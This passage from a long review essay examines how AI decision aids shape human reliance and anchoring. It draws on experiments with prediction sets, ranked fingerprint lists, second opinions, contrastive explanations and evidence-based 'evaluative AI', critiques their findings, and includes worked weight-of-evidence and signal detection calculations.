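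None of this shows how doctors would respond to a forced choice. The people in the photograph experiment were online workers, and a wrong label had no serious consequences for them. A doctor who is sure her patient has a disease outside the set would have to enter a diagnosis she believes is false.

### When the right answer is missing

The last row of Zhang's table covers 10 photographs, which people without suggestions labeled correctly 52.2% of the time. The system's single answer was wrong for 9 of the 10, and people who saw it were right 40.9% of the time. The list of the system's top ten answers left out the right label for 8 of the 10, and people who saw that list were right 30.1% of the time. A misleading list therefore did more harm than a misleading single answer, which fits Spitzer's finding that radiologists followed wrong advice more often when it headed a list of five.

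People shown a single answer may have been more likely to look for alternatives. About 60% of them reported exploring the full range of labels to find a better match, compared with 23% and 28% of those shown longer displays. The top-ten list was also ranked and included percentages, so its length may not have been the only cause.

The conformal sets did less harm on these photographs because they still contained the right label for 9 of the 10. This was partly luck, since the 95% guarantee no longer applied to the altered images, and the researchers say the rate tended to stay around 80% in other samples they tried. In the blog post *conformal prediction and people* (2024), one of them doubts that designers would know in advance whether their sets would contain the right label this often. Zhang and colleagues also say it is unclear whether long sets would still help if they contained the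 right answer less often.

People don't always choose the right answer when the set includes it. When people who were shown a set of labels mislabelled an ordinary photograph, the right label was in the set 60% of the time.

People can also do worse with a set than without one when the system is weak on certain kinds of cases. In the object task, people with conformal sets tended to be less accurate than unaided people on objects that the system recognized poorly, such as bandages, batteries and blankets. Averaged over all objects, the sets still contained the correct answer about 94% of the time, as stated on the screen. A doctor would face the same problem with a system that is reliable overall but often misses one rare disease.

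### Did anyone measure anchoring?

None of the three main experiments asked people for their own answer before showing them a set of candidate answers. Zhang's experiment comes closest to measuring anchoring because it included an unaided group. On some photographs, people did worse with advice than without it, so the advice must have led some of them away from labels they would otherwise have got right. But this is not necessarily anchoring, because the single answer came with a confidence percentage that was unreliable for altered images, and it can be reasonable to follow a suggestion shown with high confidence.

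Sets also make it harder to say what counts as following the advice. Someone who gives the same wrong label as a single suggestion has probably followed it or made the same mistake. But someone shown 91 labels could easily choose one of them without being influenced.

Mishra and Schoeffer (2026), in *A Framework for Measuring Appropriate Reliance on Set-Valued AI Advice*, propose measuring reliance on a set of candidate answers by asking people for their own answer before and after they see the set. They calculate how often people correctly rely on the AI and how often people correctly rely on their own judgment. For numerical advice given as a range, they measure whether people used the advice and whether it brought their answers closer to the truth.

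An experiment of this kind could show whether a set of answers also anchors doctors. A doctor who suspects muscular pain might drop the idea after seeing "pulmonary embolism or pneumonia". Often she should, because the set contains the right diagnosis for 9 patients in 10. But dropping it just as readily when her own examination gives strong evidence for muscular pain would be a sign of anchoring.

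## Does ranking the options, or marking a favourite, bring the anchor back?

A ranked list of diagnoses in effect gives a doctor a recommendation and some alternatives. The radiologists in Spitzer's study often followed a wrong diagnosis at the top of a list. In the 2007 command study, an aid's errors still did more harm when it showed three options than when it showed plain information.

Other researchers have changed the order of the candidates or shown an alternative beside the AI's recommendation. Seeing the alternative sometimes made people less likely to follow the AI, but rarely made their decisions more accurate.

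### Moving the right fingerprint down the list

When police find a fingerprint at a crime scene, a program can search a database and return a list of similar prints, with the most similar first. An examiner then compares each one with the print from the scene and judges the pair a match, a non-match or inconclusive. *Impact of Human-Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science* (Dror, Wertheim and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment on whether the order of the list affects those judgements. *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability* (Dror and Wertheim, 2011) is a longer account of this experiment and two more.

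In the first experiment, 23 qualified examiners received lists for 160 marks as part of their normal work, without knowing they were in a study. Each list had 10 or 20 candidates. For the same mark, the true match was at the top of some examiners' lists and further down others'. About half of the lists did not contain the true match. Examiners had to compare every candidate, even after finding a match.

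| Place of the true match | Share of examiners' comparisons that missed it |
|---|---|
| First | 26.2% |
| Second or third | 28.3% |
| Eighth (of 10) or fifteenth (of 20) | 31.3% |
| Last | 26.3% |

A miss means the examiner rejected the true match or called it inconclusive. Chance could explain the differences in misses between positions. But examiners spent longer on a matching print when it was listed first than anywhere else. Only the prints' positions changed, so this is cleaner evidence of the ranking's influence than a count of how often people agree with a computer.

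Dror and Wertheim argue that the shorter inspections also led to mistakes. Examiners missed more matches when they compared prints quickly, and among quick comparisons they missed more when the match was below first place. However, position also affected how long examiners looked. An examiner who expects a match in first place may finish quickly only when the match is obvious, so the quick comparisons there may have been easier. In their statistical model, the advantage of first place shrinks as comparisons get longer and eventually reverses, which fits the lack of an overall effect.

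The third experiment used new prints and again varied the match's position in the list. This time, position had no reliable overall effect on misses or inspection time.

The examiners also wrongly declared a match 49 times in the first experiment's 55,200 comparisons, mostly with the first or second candidate. Some of these may have been slips, since in 37 of the 49 cases the examiner had marked more than one match in the same list, perhaps by clicking a button twice. The other 12 were still mostly near the top of the list.

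The program puts the most similar prints at the top of the list, so a false match there may result from similarity rather than ranking. Dror and Wertheim reply that similarity can't be the whole explanation, because some examiners chose a wrong print when the true match was lower on the same list. But examiners judged each print separately, so a close lookalike could fool them whether or not the true match came later. In the four false matches of this kind in the 20-candidate lists, the examiner had also marked another print, so these may have been slips too.

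It usually makes sense to look hardest at the top of the list, because most of the true matches that these programs find are in first place. The examiners could not have known that the researchers had moved them. The risk of a false match grows with the size of the database, since a search of millions of prints is more likely to turn up a lookalike than a search of the 3,000 or so sets of prints used here. Dror and Wertheim cite the investigation of the Madrid train bombing, in which examiners wrongly matched a remarkably similar print found by a computer search.

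Face-recognition programs also return lists of possible matches for a person to check. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* treats the fingerprint result as a case of automation bias, in which an examiner lets the program's output replace rather than supplement her own judgment. A lookalike at the top of the list could mislead an investigator in the same way as a similar fingerprint from the wrong person.

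### A second opinion beside the recommendation

Designers can also keep the recommendation and show an alternative next to it, such as the system's own second choice. Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that showing the AI's top two answers could reduce overreliance in some situations, according to *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025).

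The competing answer could also come from another person. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, asked 428 online workers to judge whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. Everyone saw an AI's answers, which were right for 15 reviews and wrong for 5. Some also saw another worker's answer to each review. The researchers had collected these second opinions beforehand from people working without the AI, and sorted them by how often they agreed with the AI.

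| Second opinions | Agreement with the AI | Fall in overreliance (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| From workers who often agreed | 77% | 0.26 |
| From workers who agreed about half the time | 51% | 0.31 |
| From workers who seldom agreed | 30% | 0.44 |

Second opinions made people less likely to follow the AI, both when it was wrong and when it was right. Overall accuracy did not change significantly. People took longer to decide and became more confident in their correct answers.

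The AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so over-reliance had to fall by three percentage points to make up for each point that under-reliance rose. That is hard to achieve with any display that makes people doubt a good aid. Lu and colleagues give a similar explanation, noting that the second opinions often disagreed with the AI on reviews where the AI was correct.

One group of workers disagreed with the AI on about 14 of the 20 reviews. The AI was wrong on only 5, so these workers must have been wrong on at least 9. Yet their opinions reduced overreliance more than those of the workers who usually agreed with the AI. People seem to have responded to the disagreement itself, without being able to tell whether it was justified.

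In a second experiment with 516 people, the results were similar when the researchers said the second opinions came from another AI. In a third, with 336 people, some participants could choose when to see a second opinion. Those who asked for at least one relied less on wrong advice than similar people who never saw any, and they did not reject more of the AI's correct answers. This happened only when the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. Asking may help because people can save the second opinion for reviews they find doubtful, but people who ask may also differ from those who don't.

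None of the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, so the fall in overreliance could mean that the second opinion weakened an anchor, or that people reasonably trusted the AI less once they saw somebody disagree with it.

### When the alternative is there to lose

Buçinca and colleagues used contrastive explanations, which give reasons why the AI's choice is better than a particular alternative, ideally the one the user had in mind. An ordinary explanation gives reasons for the AI's choice without comparing it to that alternative.

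In one experiment, 628 online participants chose the best of seven exercises for invented people. One of these people was Natalie, a 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. The screen showed resistance training as the exercise many people would choose for her and pilates as the AI's suggestion, with an explanation that resistance training might build more muscle but pilates would do more for her flexibility. The alternative to the AI's suggestion came from a model of which exercises ordinary people tend to choose.

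Other participants saw an ordinary explanation, a comparison with a randomly chosen exercise, or no AI. A fifth group chose an exercise first, and the AI then explained why its choice was better than theirs. If they had already chosen the AI's exercise, they saw an ordinary explanation supporting it. The AI was right for 10 of the 14 invented people. Afterwards, everyone took a short test without the AI.

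| What participants saw | Overreliance | Correct on the later test |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 32% |
| Ordinary explanation | 58% | 39% |
| Comparison with a likely human choice | 58% | 47% |
| Comparison with a random choice | 54% | 41% |
| Comparison with their own first choice | 59% | 43% |

People who saw the comparison with a likely human choice learned more than those who saw an ordinary explanation. While using the AI, the two groups were about equally accurate (56% and 58%, respectively) and followed its wrong advice equally often. On the questions the AI got wrong, people with any form of AI help were right 14% of the time, compared with 29% for people working without it.

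Buçinca and colleagues think the alternative failed to reduce overreliance because it was too weak. When the AI was wrong, it recommended the wrong exercise that people were most likely to choose, and the alternative was the next most likely wrong choice. People who compared the two sensibly would often prefer the AI's recommendation. This fits Hirt and Markman's finding that an implausible alternative can make the leading answer look stronger.

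The results from the group that chose first suggest that a better alternative might not have been enough. People without AI help correctly answered 29% of the questions the AI got wrong, so this group's first choices must sometimes have been right when the AI was wrong. Yet they followed the wrong advice as often as everyone else. Answering first had reduced overreliance in earlier studies, but the explanations in those studies did not include criticism of the person's answer. Here, the explanation presented the AI's choice as better than the person's, even when the person had been right. A good alternative may help little if people see only reasons to reject it.

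The random comparison weakly supports the same conclusion. When the AI was wrong, a randomly chosen alternative would have been the correct exercise about one time in six. Overreliance was 4 points lower in the random-comparison group, which could easily be due to chance. A proper test would show the correct answer beside the AI's wrong one and vary only whether the explanation favours the AI's answer.

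### Conflicting answers with no favourite

A language model can give different answers when asked the same question twice, and a designer could show both without saying which is better. *One vs. Many* (Lee, Son and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 252 people, using the question of which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. The correct answer was the United Kingdom, but ChatGPT sometimes said Germany. The researchers edited its passages so that the right and wrong versions had similar arguments and details.

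Participants gave their own answer, then read one, two or three passages and answered questions about the topic. This shows how many people changed their minds. The table counts people whose first answer differed from the answer in all or most of the passages, leaving out pairs of passages that disagreed.

| Passages | Moved from a wrong answer to the correct one | Moved from the correct answer to a wrong one |
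|---|---|---|
| One passage, or several that agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Three passages, two against one | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

When the passages agreed on an answer, almost everyone adopted it. When one passage disagreed with the other two, more people kept their first answer, but they did so about as often when that answer was wrong as when it was right, so the disagreement didn't help them tell when the AI was wrong. The exact figures are uncertain with so few people, but the pattern is similar to the one with second opinions.

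Lee and colleagues are more optimistic because people who saw conflicting passages scored higher on questions about the topic than people who saw consistent ones. But the two groups scored about the same before the researchers adjusted for other differences, such as the share of passages that were correct and which kind came first. Several participants said the conflict made them stop and read more carefully, which could explain the gain, if it is real.

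Two passages worked better than three. In simulations based on the study's data, with models that were right 50% to 98% of the time, people understood more from two passages than from one at every accuracy level, and less from three. People who read three may have had too much to compare, or they may have stopped comparing and chosen the most frequent answer. One participant was confident in the answer "Germany" because it had appeared in two of the three passages. Repeated answers from one model are weak evidence, since the same gap in its training can produce the same mistake each time.

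The order of the passages mattered even though nothing on the screen marked a favourite. Other things being equal, people scored about a quarter of a standard deviation lower on the main question when a wrong passage came first. Someone who reads "Germany" and then "United Kingdom" has the same information as someone who reads them the other way round, so the first answer seems to have had more influence than it should have. This result comes closer to measuring anchoring than the overreliance figures do. But the experiment used a single factual question, and a different question might produce a larger or smaller effect.

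### Would a random order help?

Shuffling a list can't remove the advantage of first place, because some answer has to come first, but it can stop the system's favourite from always getting that advantage. If the favourite is a wrong diagnosis, a shuffled list of three will put it first for only a third of the doctors who see the list. Kostopoulou's lists for GPs were shuffled this way.

In their second experiment, Dror and Wertheim shuffled the candidate prints on some of the lists they gave fingerprint examiners. The odds of missing a true match were about 1.5 times as high on shuffled lists as on unshuffled ones. However, the scores on the screen did not move with the prints, so the true match often had a low score beside it (1,539 on average, compared with 2,936 on unshuffled lists). Examiners therefore saw what looked like an ordinary ranking but was wrong. The experiment tested misleading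 information, and examiners who knew that the order was random and saw no scores might have responded differently.

Dror and Wertheim say it would be easy to shuffle the list given to fingerprint examiners, but it is far from clear that anyone should, because an accurate ranking may help more than it biases. *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* describes a fingerprint service that is considering removing the scores and shuffling the candidates, and likewise recommends more research first. Shuffling would also slow down examiners who may stop as soon as they find a match. If the match is first on a list of 20, they need one comparison, compared with an average of 10.5 if the list is in random order.

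A doctor who has to guess from a shuffled list will be right less often than if she chose the system's favourite, as with the unranked list for the woman with chest pain. The loss grows with the favourite's lead. If three diagnoses have probabilities of 36%, 33% and 31%, she gets about 3 fewer diagnoses right in every 100 by guessing, but if the favourite has 95%, she gets about 62 fewer right. A designer could therefore hide the order when the leading diagnoses are nearly tied and mark the favourite when it is far ahead. This would leave the anchor in place when the system is confidently wrong, as a prediction set with only one answer does. Another option is to keep the favourite on the screen and let the doctor explore the alternatives herself, as Benk and Miller did in one condition of a 2026 experiment.

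## Does evidence for and against each option work better than a recommendation?

To reduce the risk that a recommended diagnosis will anchor a doctor, a designer can remove the recommendation and show the evidence for and against each diagnosis instead. Researchers have tested this approach, called hypothesis-driven support, with house prices, incomes and word puzzles. With house prices, people who saw the evidence agreed with the system's mistakes less often than people who saw a recommendation. With incomes, the evidence did not improve people's estimates. With word puzzles, people who saw the evidence were as accurate as those who saw recommendations but made a different mix of errors.

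### Bluster and Prudence

Tim Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI! Hypothesis-Driven Decision Support*, compares two imaginary friends with excellent judgment. Bluster always tells you the answer, even when unsure of it, and then gives reasons for it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you suggest. When Miller asked the audience at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. (People may like the sound of Prudence without making better decisions with that kind of help.)

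Miller argues that AI aids behave like Bluster even when they explain themselves. Ordinary explanations and the contrastive ones that Buçinca and colleagues tested both support the recommended answer, without giving reasons against it or for an alternative. If the system recommends pulmonary embolism for the woman with chest pain, its explanation might mention her fast pulse and her lack of fever, which counts against pneumonia. The doctor would not learn that the lack of leg swelling counts against embolism, or that pneumonia would explain the cough. The aid is therefore of little further use if the doctor disagrees with the recommendation.

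He also thinks explanations direct people's attention to the wrong problem. The doctor wants to know what is causing the patient's symptoms, but an explanation helps her work out what caused the program's output. Many people don't bother to work that out, and he cites several experiments in which explanations did little to improve decisions. More recently, the trade publication DHInsights (2026) described a *Nature Medicine* study in which primary care doctors and lay people diagnosed skin lesions from images. Adding explanations to the AI's recommendation sometimes did more harm than good.

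Miller's alternative, which he calls evaluative AI, lets the doctor choose what to examine. His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions, which could have any of seven causes. The tool highlights the three most likely causes without recommending one. If the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool shows her that the lesion's colour, its scarring and its place on the patient's back support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape and itchiness count against it. She can examine the other diagnoses in the same way before deciding.

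This design follows research by Gary Klein and colleagues, which found that experts tend to narrow the possibilities by intuition and then test those that remain one at a time. Miller also cites Jenny Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on their first diagnosis did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The best decisions came from trainees who quickly settled on a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it. If that holds generally, showing the evidence against an option matters more than how many options are shown.

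Miller acknowledges that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing it takes effort. He recommends evaluative AI for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to think about. Starting from the doctor's own hypothesis, like showing a list of diagnoses, also risks replacing anchoring with confirmation bias.

### How to calculate the weight of evidence

A tool of this kind needs a way to decide what counts as evidence and how strong it is. One method is the weight of evidence, a measure the statistician I. J. Good developed, which comes straight from Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis h and a finding x, the rule is

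P(h | x) / P(not h | x) = [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)] × [P(h) / P(not h)]

The left side is the odds of the hypothesis after the finding, and the last term is the odds before it. The term in the middle is how many times more probable the finding is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

log odds after = weight of evidence + log odds before

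weight of evidence = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

A positive weight supports the hypothesis, a negative weight counts against it, and a weight of zero leaves its odds unchanged.

Suppose 60% of patients with pulmonary embolism have a finding, compared with 30% of those with pneumonia and 10% of those with muscular chest pain. If the three diagnoses are equally likely beforehand, the probability of the finding in a patient without embolism is the average of 30% and 10%, or 20%. The finding is therefore three times as likely with embolism as without it, and the natural logarithm of 3 is about 1.10.

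| Diagnosis | Finding's probability if true | Finding's probability if false | Ratio | Weight of evidence | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pulmonary embolism | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3.00 | +1.10 | 60% |
| Pneumonia | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.86 | −0.15 | 30% |
| Muscular chest pain | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.22 | −1.50 | 10% |

The last column matches the system's percentages for the woman with chest pain, so this one finding has the same effect on the percentages as all her symptoms together. The simple count in the analysis of competing hypotheses lacked these weights.

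The weight for pneumonia is slightly negative even though the finding is three times as common with pneumonia as with muscular pain. Embolism explains the finding so much better that pneumonia becomes less likely overall. A doctor who sees "evidence against pneumonia" on the screen could easily misread it to mean that pneumonia doesn't cause the finding.

Weights of evidence also leave out how common each disease is. Suppose that 80% of patients like this one have muscular pain, 15% have pneumonia and 5% have embolism. After the same finding, muscular pain is still the most probable diagnosis at 52%, and embolism has risen only to 19%. Yet the weight of evidence is about +1.52 for embolism and −1.32 for muscular pain. A doctor who picked the diagnosis with the strongest evidence, without considering how rare embolism is, would usually be wrong about these patients.

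A program can add up the weights of several findings to get a total for each diagnosis. This works well if the findings are independent. But a blood clot in the lung often causes both breathlessness and a fast pulse, so a program that adds the full weight of each may count much of the same evidence twice.

With three or more hypotheses, adding the weights is only an approximation, even when the findings are independent under each diagnosis. If the patient had two such findings, each with the probabilities in the table, the total for embolism would be 2.20 instead of the correct 1.97. Converting the three totals back into probabilities gives figures that add up to about 111%. The totals usually rank the diagnoses correctly but can occasionally put the wrong one first.

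### House prices, with half the predictions wrong

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used weights of evidence to compare Miller's approach with a recommendation. They randomly assigned 302 online participants to three groups and asked them to judge whether each of 12 houses would have a low, medium or high price. Everyone saw six facts about each house, such as its age, location and number of fireplaces, and divided 100 points among the three price ranges according to how likely each was.

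- **Recommendation:** people saw the price range the system predicted and the weights of evidence for that range.
- **Unlabelled evidence:** people saw the same weights, but not the prediction or which price range the weights referred to.
- **Evidence on every option:** people could see the weights for all three price ranges by choosing each from a menu, but not the prediction.

| | Recommendation | Unlabelled evidence | Evidence on every option |
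|---|---|---|---|
| Overreliance | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Under-reliance | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Average time, minutes | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

To measure reliance in the two groups that saw no recommendation, Le and colleagues compared people's answers with the AI's hidden prediction. People given evidence on every option had lower overreliance, higher underreliance and better Brier scores than the recommendation group, and chance would not easily explain these differences. Both groups took about the same amount of time.

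The middle group helps explain why. Taking away the prediction lowered overreliance by 20 points. Adding evidence on the other two price ranges lowered it by only one more, but reduced under-reliance from 41% to 24%. People who saw unlabelled evidence disagreed with the system more often, whether it was right or wrong.

People with evidence on every option were also better at telling the system's correct predictions from its wrong ones. They agreed with 76% of the correct predictions and 53% of the wrong ones, a gap of 22 points when calculated from unrounded figures. The gap was 8 points with a recommendation and 5 with unlabelled evidence. Guo and colleagues had traced most of people's losses in an earlier experiment to an inability to tell good advice from bad, and most of the displays in the previous sections did little to help with this.

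But the researchers chose the houses so that the system was wrong about 6 of the 12. Such an inaccurate aid would be of little use in practice. With a more accurate one, the under-reliance would do more harm and the lower overreliance would help less. Nobody judged the houses without help, so it is also unclear how often people on their own would have made the same mistakes as the system.

The better Brier score is less impressive than it looks. Le and colleagues' formula compares the likelihood a person gave her answer with whether it was right. Someone who gave her preferred price range 50 points for every house would score 0.25, better than any group's average. All three groups were therefore overconfident on the whole. The group with evidence on every option may have scored better because its members were right more often, less confident when wrong, or both.

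Miller expected people to feel more in control when given evidence for and against each option, and to find it harder work. After the task, participants who saw this evidence rated control, difficulty and trust similarly to the recommendation group. Each participant used only one version, so nobody could compare them.

### When all the evidence points the wrong way

In a second experiment, Le and colleagues asked 95 new participants to do the same task and explain each answer in writing. For 10 of the 12 houses, people who saw evidence on every option mentioned it more often than the other groups did. People who saw unlabelled evidence often ignored it and reasoned from the facts about the house, apparently because they couldn't tell which price the evidence supported.

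For one house, the evidence for a low price was about as strong as the evidence for a medium price. Participants noticed this, and several explained why they found the choice difficult. A recommendation would not have shown how close the two options were. The format probably helps most in cases like this, since the researchers had deliberately included six houses that the system was very uncertain about.

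Another house had a high price, but all six facts supported a medium price and some counted strongly against a high one. Everyone who saw this evidence chose medium. Withholding the recommendation made no difference. Similarly, a wrong status display misled pilots about where ice had formed. Le and colleagues call such evidence deceptive and don't offer a solution. An aid can hardly warn people about it, because its calculations don't reveal the error.

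### Incomes, with evidence on request

In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) tested Miller's idea with an unaided group for comparison. He asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. Participants saw 20 facts about each stranger, such as age, education and part-time work. They received a fixed £3 and could earn up to £6 more for accurate estimates. Kornowicz offered a high bonus for only four answers so that each decision would feel important.

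The system was a simple statistical model that classified 15 of the 20 strangers in the experiment correctly. Kornowicz produced the evidence with SHAP, a method that divides a model's prediction into contributions from each fact. The screen showed these contributions as bars and described them in words. People in the evaluative group had to press one button to see the evidence for a high income and another to see the evidence against it.

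| What people saw | People | Brier score (lower is better) | Seconds per stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62 | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 77 | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 64 | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 81 | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 91 | 0.230 | 52 |

In the overall test, Brier scores did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.154, corrected for testing several hypotheses). People in every group shown evidence took longer than those who worked alone or saw only a recommendation. They did not rate the task as more demanding, perhaps because the extra time was short.

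The formats may have differed in how well they worked, even though the result was not significant. The evaluative group had the worst average score, not far from the 0.25 that anyone could get by leaving the slider at its starting position of 50% each time. The published averages and spreads give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02 to 0.09 for the gap between this group and the recommendation group. That interval overstates the case against evidence on request, because it compares the best and worst of five groups, chosen after seeing the results. Scores based on four guesses also depend heavily on luck. Still, the experiment gives no reason to think that evidence on request helped, and some reason to suspect that it did harm.

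Not everybody looked at the evidence. Of the 91 people who had to ask for it, 57 (63%) opened both sides for every stranger. People usually opened the two sides within a few seconds of each other, so there is little sign that they looked only for support for their first impression. They could still have shown confirmation bias by taking only one side seriously.

Kornowicz also asked people to describe how they had made their estimates. Those without AI mentioned an average of 3.1 of the facts about the strangers, compared with 1.6 in the evaluative group and 2.0 in the group with only a recommendation. He suggests that people with any kind of AI left some of the thinking to it, which Miller's format was supposed to prevent. However, people who had an AI could also write about it, so the lower counts may partly reflect what they chose to mention rather than what they considered.

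### Sensitivity and criterion

Suppose two doctors each see 100 patients with an embolism and 100 without. The first diagnoses an embolism in 80 of the patients who have one and 20 of those who don't. The second is more cautious about making the diagnosis, and diagnoses an embolism in 60 of the patients who have one and 8 of those who don't. Signal detection theory separates how well each doctor can tell the patients apart from how much evidence each requires before diagnosing an embolism.

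sensitivity: d′ = Z(hit rate) − Z(false-alarm rate)

criterion: c = −0.5 × [Z(hit rate) + Z(false-alarm rate)]

Z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 80% becomes about 0.84. The first doctor has a sensitivity of 0.84 − (−0.84) = 1.68 and a criterion of 0. The second has almost the same sensitivity, 1.66, but a criterion of 0.58. A positive criterion is called conservative because the person says yes less readily. A negative one is called liberal.

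In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used these measures to look for effects that would not show up in accuracy alone. They analysed the answers of 290 people in the UK, who judged whether each set of 16 words contained a particular theme. The puzzles included words that seemed to belong to a theme but didn't. A hit was accepting a theme that was there, and a false alarm was accepting one that wasn't.

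Some people worked alone, and others received help based on GPT-4 answers that the researchers had calibrated to be right 70% of the time. The help took four forms: a recommendation, a recommendation with an explanation, a recommendation with tools for exploring other interpretations, or evidence without a recommendation. Everyone did 10 practice puzzles with feedback and then 10 more without feedback.

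People given only evidence took the longest, 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 for those given a plain recommendation. Brier scores and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, but their criterion did. The table's figures add each group's estimated shift to the baseline from the researchers' statistical model.

| What people saw | Shift in criterion | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
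| No AI | – | 1.16 |
| Evidence without a recommendation | −0.09 | 1.07 |
| Recommendation | −0.19 | 0.97 |
| Recommendation and other interpretations to explore | −0.21 | 0.95 |
| Recommendation and explanation | −0.34 | 0.82 |

All three groups with a recommendation required reliably less evidence than people working alone. For the group shown only evidence, the difference could be due to chance. The difference was largest when the recommendation came with an explanation, which fits Miller's complaint that explanations persuade people of one answer. Letting people explore other interpretations did not reduce the difference, so these results don't support the compromise of showing the recommendation beside some alternatives.

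The contrast between evidence and a plain recommendation is less certain than Benk and Miller conclude. They compared each group with people working alone, but don't report testing the evidence and plain-recommendation groups against each other. The two shifts differ by only 0.10, and each has a standard error of 0.06. The 0.25 difference between evidence alone and a recommendation with an explanation is more convincing.

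### Is a lower criterion a bias?

Benk and Miller call the shift a "hidden bias" and say that recommendations pushed people towards a liberal strategy. But a neutral criterion is 0, and the baseline was 1.16, which is strongly conservative. The groups with recommendations moved towards neutral and remained well on the conservative side. (The baseline comes from a statistical model that may also have adjusted for differences such as age, so it may not be the exact average for people working alone.)

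Suppose both groups have a sensitivity of 1 and judge 100 true themes and 100 false ones. With a criterion of 1.16, people would accept about 25 of the true themes and 5 of the false ones. With a criterion of 0.82, they would accept about 37 true themes and 9 false ones. The lower criterion would add 4 false alarms and prevent 12 misses, so people would be right more often. If true and false themes are equally common and both kinds of error are equally bad, the best criterion is 0.

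Whether a shift does harm therefore depends on how serious each kind of error is. Benk and Miller introduce their study with two forensic analysts looking for suspects, where a false match could send an innocent person to prison. A high criterion makes sense there, and a program that lowers it without anyone noticing is dangerous. For the woman with chest pain, missing an embolism could be fatal, while a false alarm might lead only to an unnecessary scan. If a doctor was too reluctant to suspect embolism, an aid that made her readier to do so would help her patients.

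The overall criterion can also fall without anyone lowering their standards. People working alone rarely accepted a theme, so if the AI accepted themes more often, following some of its recommendations would raise both their hits and their false alarms. Someone who sensibly combines the words with the AI's recommendation should need less evidence from the words when the AI recommends accepting a theme, and more when it recommends rejecting one. Calculating the criterion separately for each kind of recommendation would show whether people did this or became more willing to accept themes in general.

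Benk and Miller found that the criterion fell from practice to test for people who saw a recommendation, with or without an explanation, but not for people who worked alone or saw only evidence. They describe the recommendation as a "moving anchor". The drop could be due to anchoring, but people had also just learned from the feedback how often the AI was right, so they may have had good reason to rely on it more.

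Each phase had only 10 puzzles, so the individual measurements are rough. Someone who accepts none of the false themes has a false-alarm rate of 0, for which Z has no finite value, so researchers have to adjust such scores before using the formula. The claim that experts are as susceptible as novices is based on comparing members of the public who knew more about this kind of puzzle with those who knew less, so it may not hold for professionals.

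### Why the three results differ

The experiments differed in several ways at once, and any of them could explain why only the house-price study found a clear benefit.

| | House prices | Incomes | Word puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Decisions per person | 12 | 4 | 20 |
| System correct | 50% | 75% | 70% |
| Access to the evidence | Menu, with one option's evidence already open | Two buttons, or everything on display | Tools for exploring it |
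| Accuracy with evidence compared with a recommendation | Better Brier score | No significant difference | No significant difference |

With two possible answers, evidence for one is evidence against the other. An income is either above the median or not, so an explanation of the system's prediction also gives all the evidence on the alternative. With three price ranges, the recommendation group saw evidence on only one range while the other group saw evidence on all three, so the groups differed in how much information they received as well as in its format. Le and colleagues expect larger benefits with more options, which seems plausible for diagnosis, although reading about seven diseases would take more effort than reading about three.

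The house-price experiment had no group that saw both a recommendation and the evidence on every option, so we can't tell how well people would have used the full evidence alongside the prediction. The Kornowicz study did include a group that saw both a recommendation and evidence. That group's Brier score was slightly worse than that of people who saw only the evidence, but the difference could be due to chance.

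How people get the evidence may matter too. Kornowicz points out that participants in the house-price study saw the evidence for a low price by default, which may have anchored them on that range. He avoided this by making people ask for the evidence, but over a third of them didn't always ask. People who saw the same evidence automatically had a better average score (0.185 compared with 0.230, where lower is better), though he found no significant difference overall. Giving people control over what they see is central to Miller's proposal, but it seems to have led to worse scores in this experiment.

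The model's accuracy limits how much any display can help. In the income study, the model's Brier score was 0.178 and unaided people averaged 0.200, so even people who copied the model exactly would have improved only slightly. Kornowicz suggests this may explain his result. In the house-price study, by contrast, the system was wrong half the time, so any format that made people less likely to agree with its mistakes had plenty of opportunity to help.

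Kornowicz also found in a pretest that people didn't understand bar charts like those in the house-price study, so he added written descriptions. Yet Le and colleagues' participants often mentioned the evidence when giving their reasons. They had practised with three worked examples, which may have mattered more than the choice between bars and words.

### Does the evidence give away the answer?

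People can often work out a hidden recommendation from the evidence. Le and colleagues note that when all the hypotheses start out equally likely, as they did in the house-price study, the system's prediction can be the hypothesis with the largest total weight. People can find it by comparing the bars. This is even easier with two options, because the longer set of bars shows which one the model favors.

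In their training, Le and colleagues encouraged people to read the evidence this way. In one practice example, every fact supported a medium price, and they told participants that this was a reason to be confident in choosing medium. They even taught the group with unlabelled evidence how to deduce the hidden prediction. After this training, people with evidence on every option matched the system's wrong predictions 53% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. They would probably have made some of those mistakes anyway.

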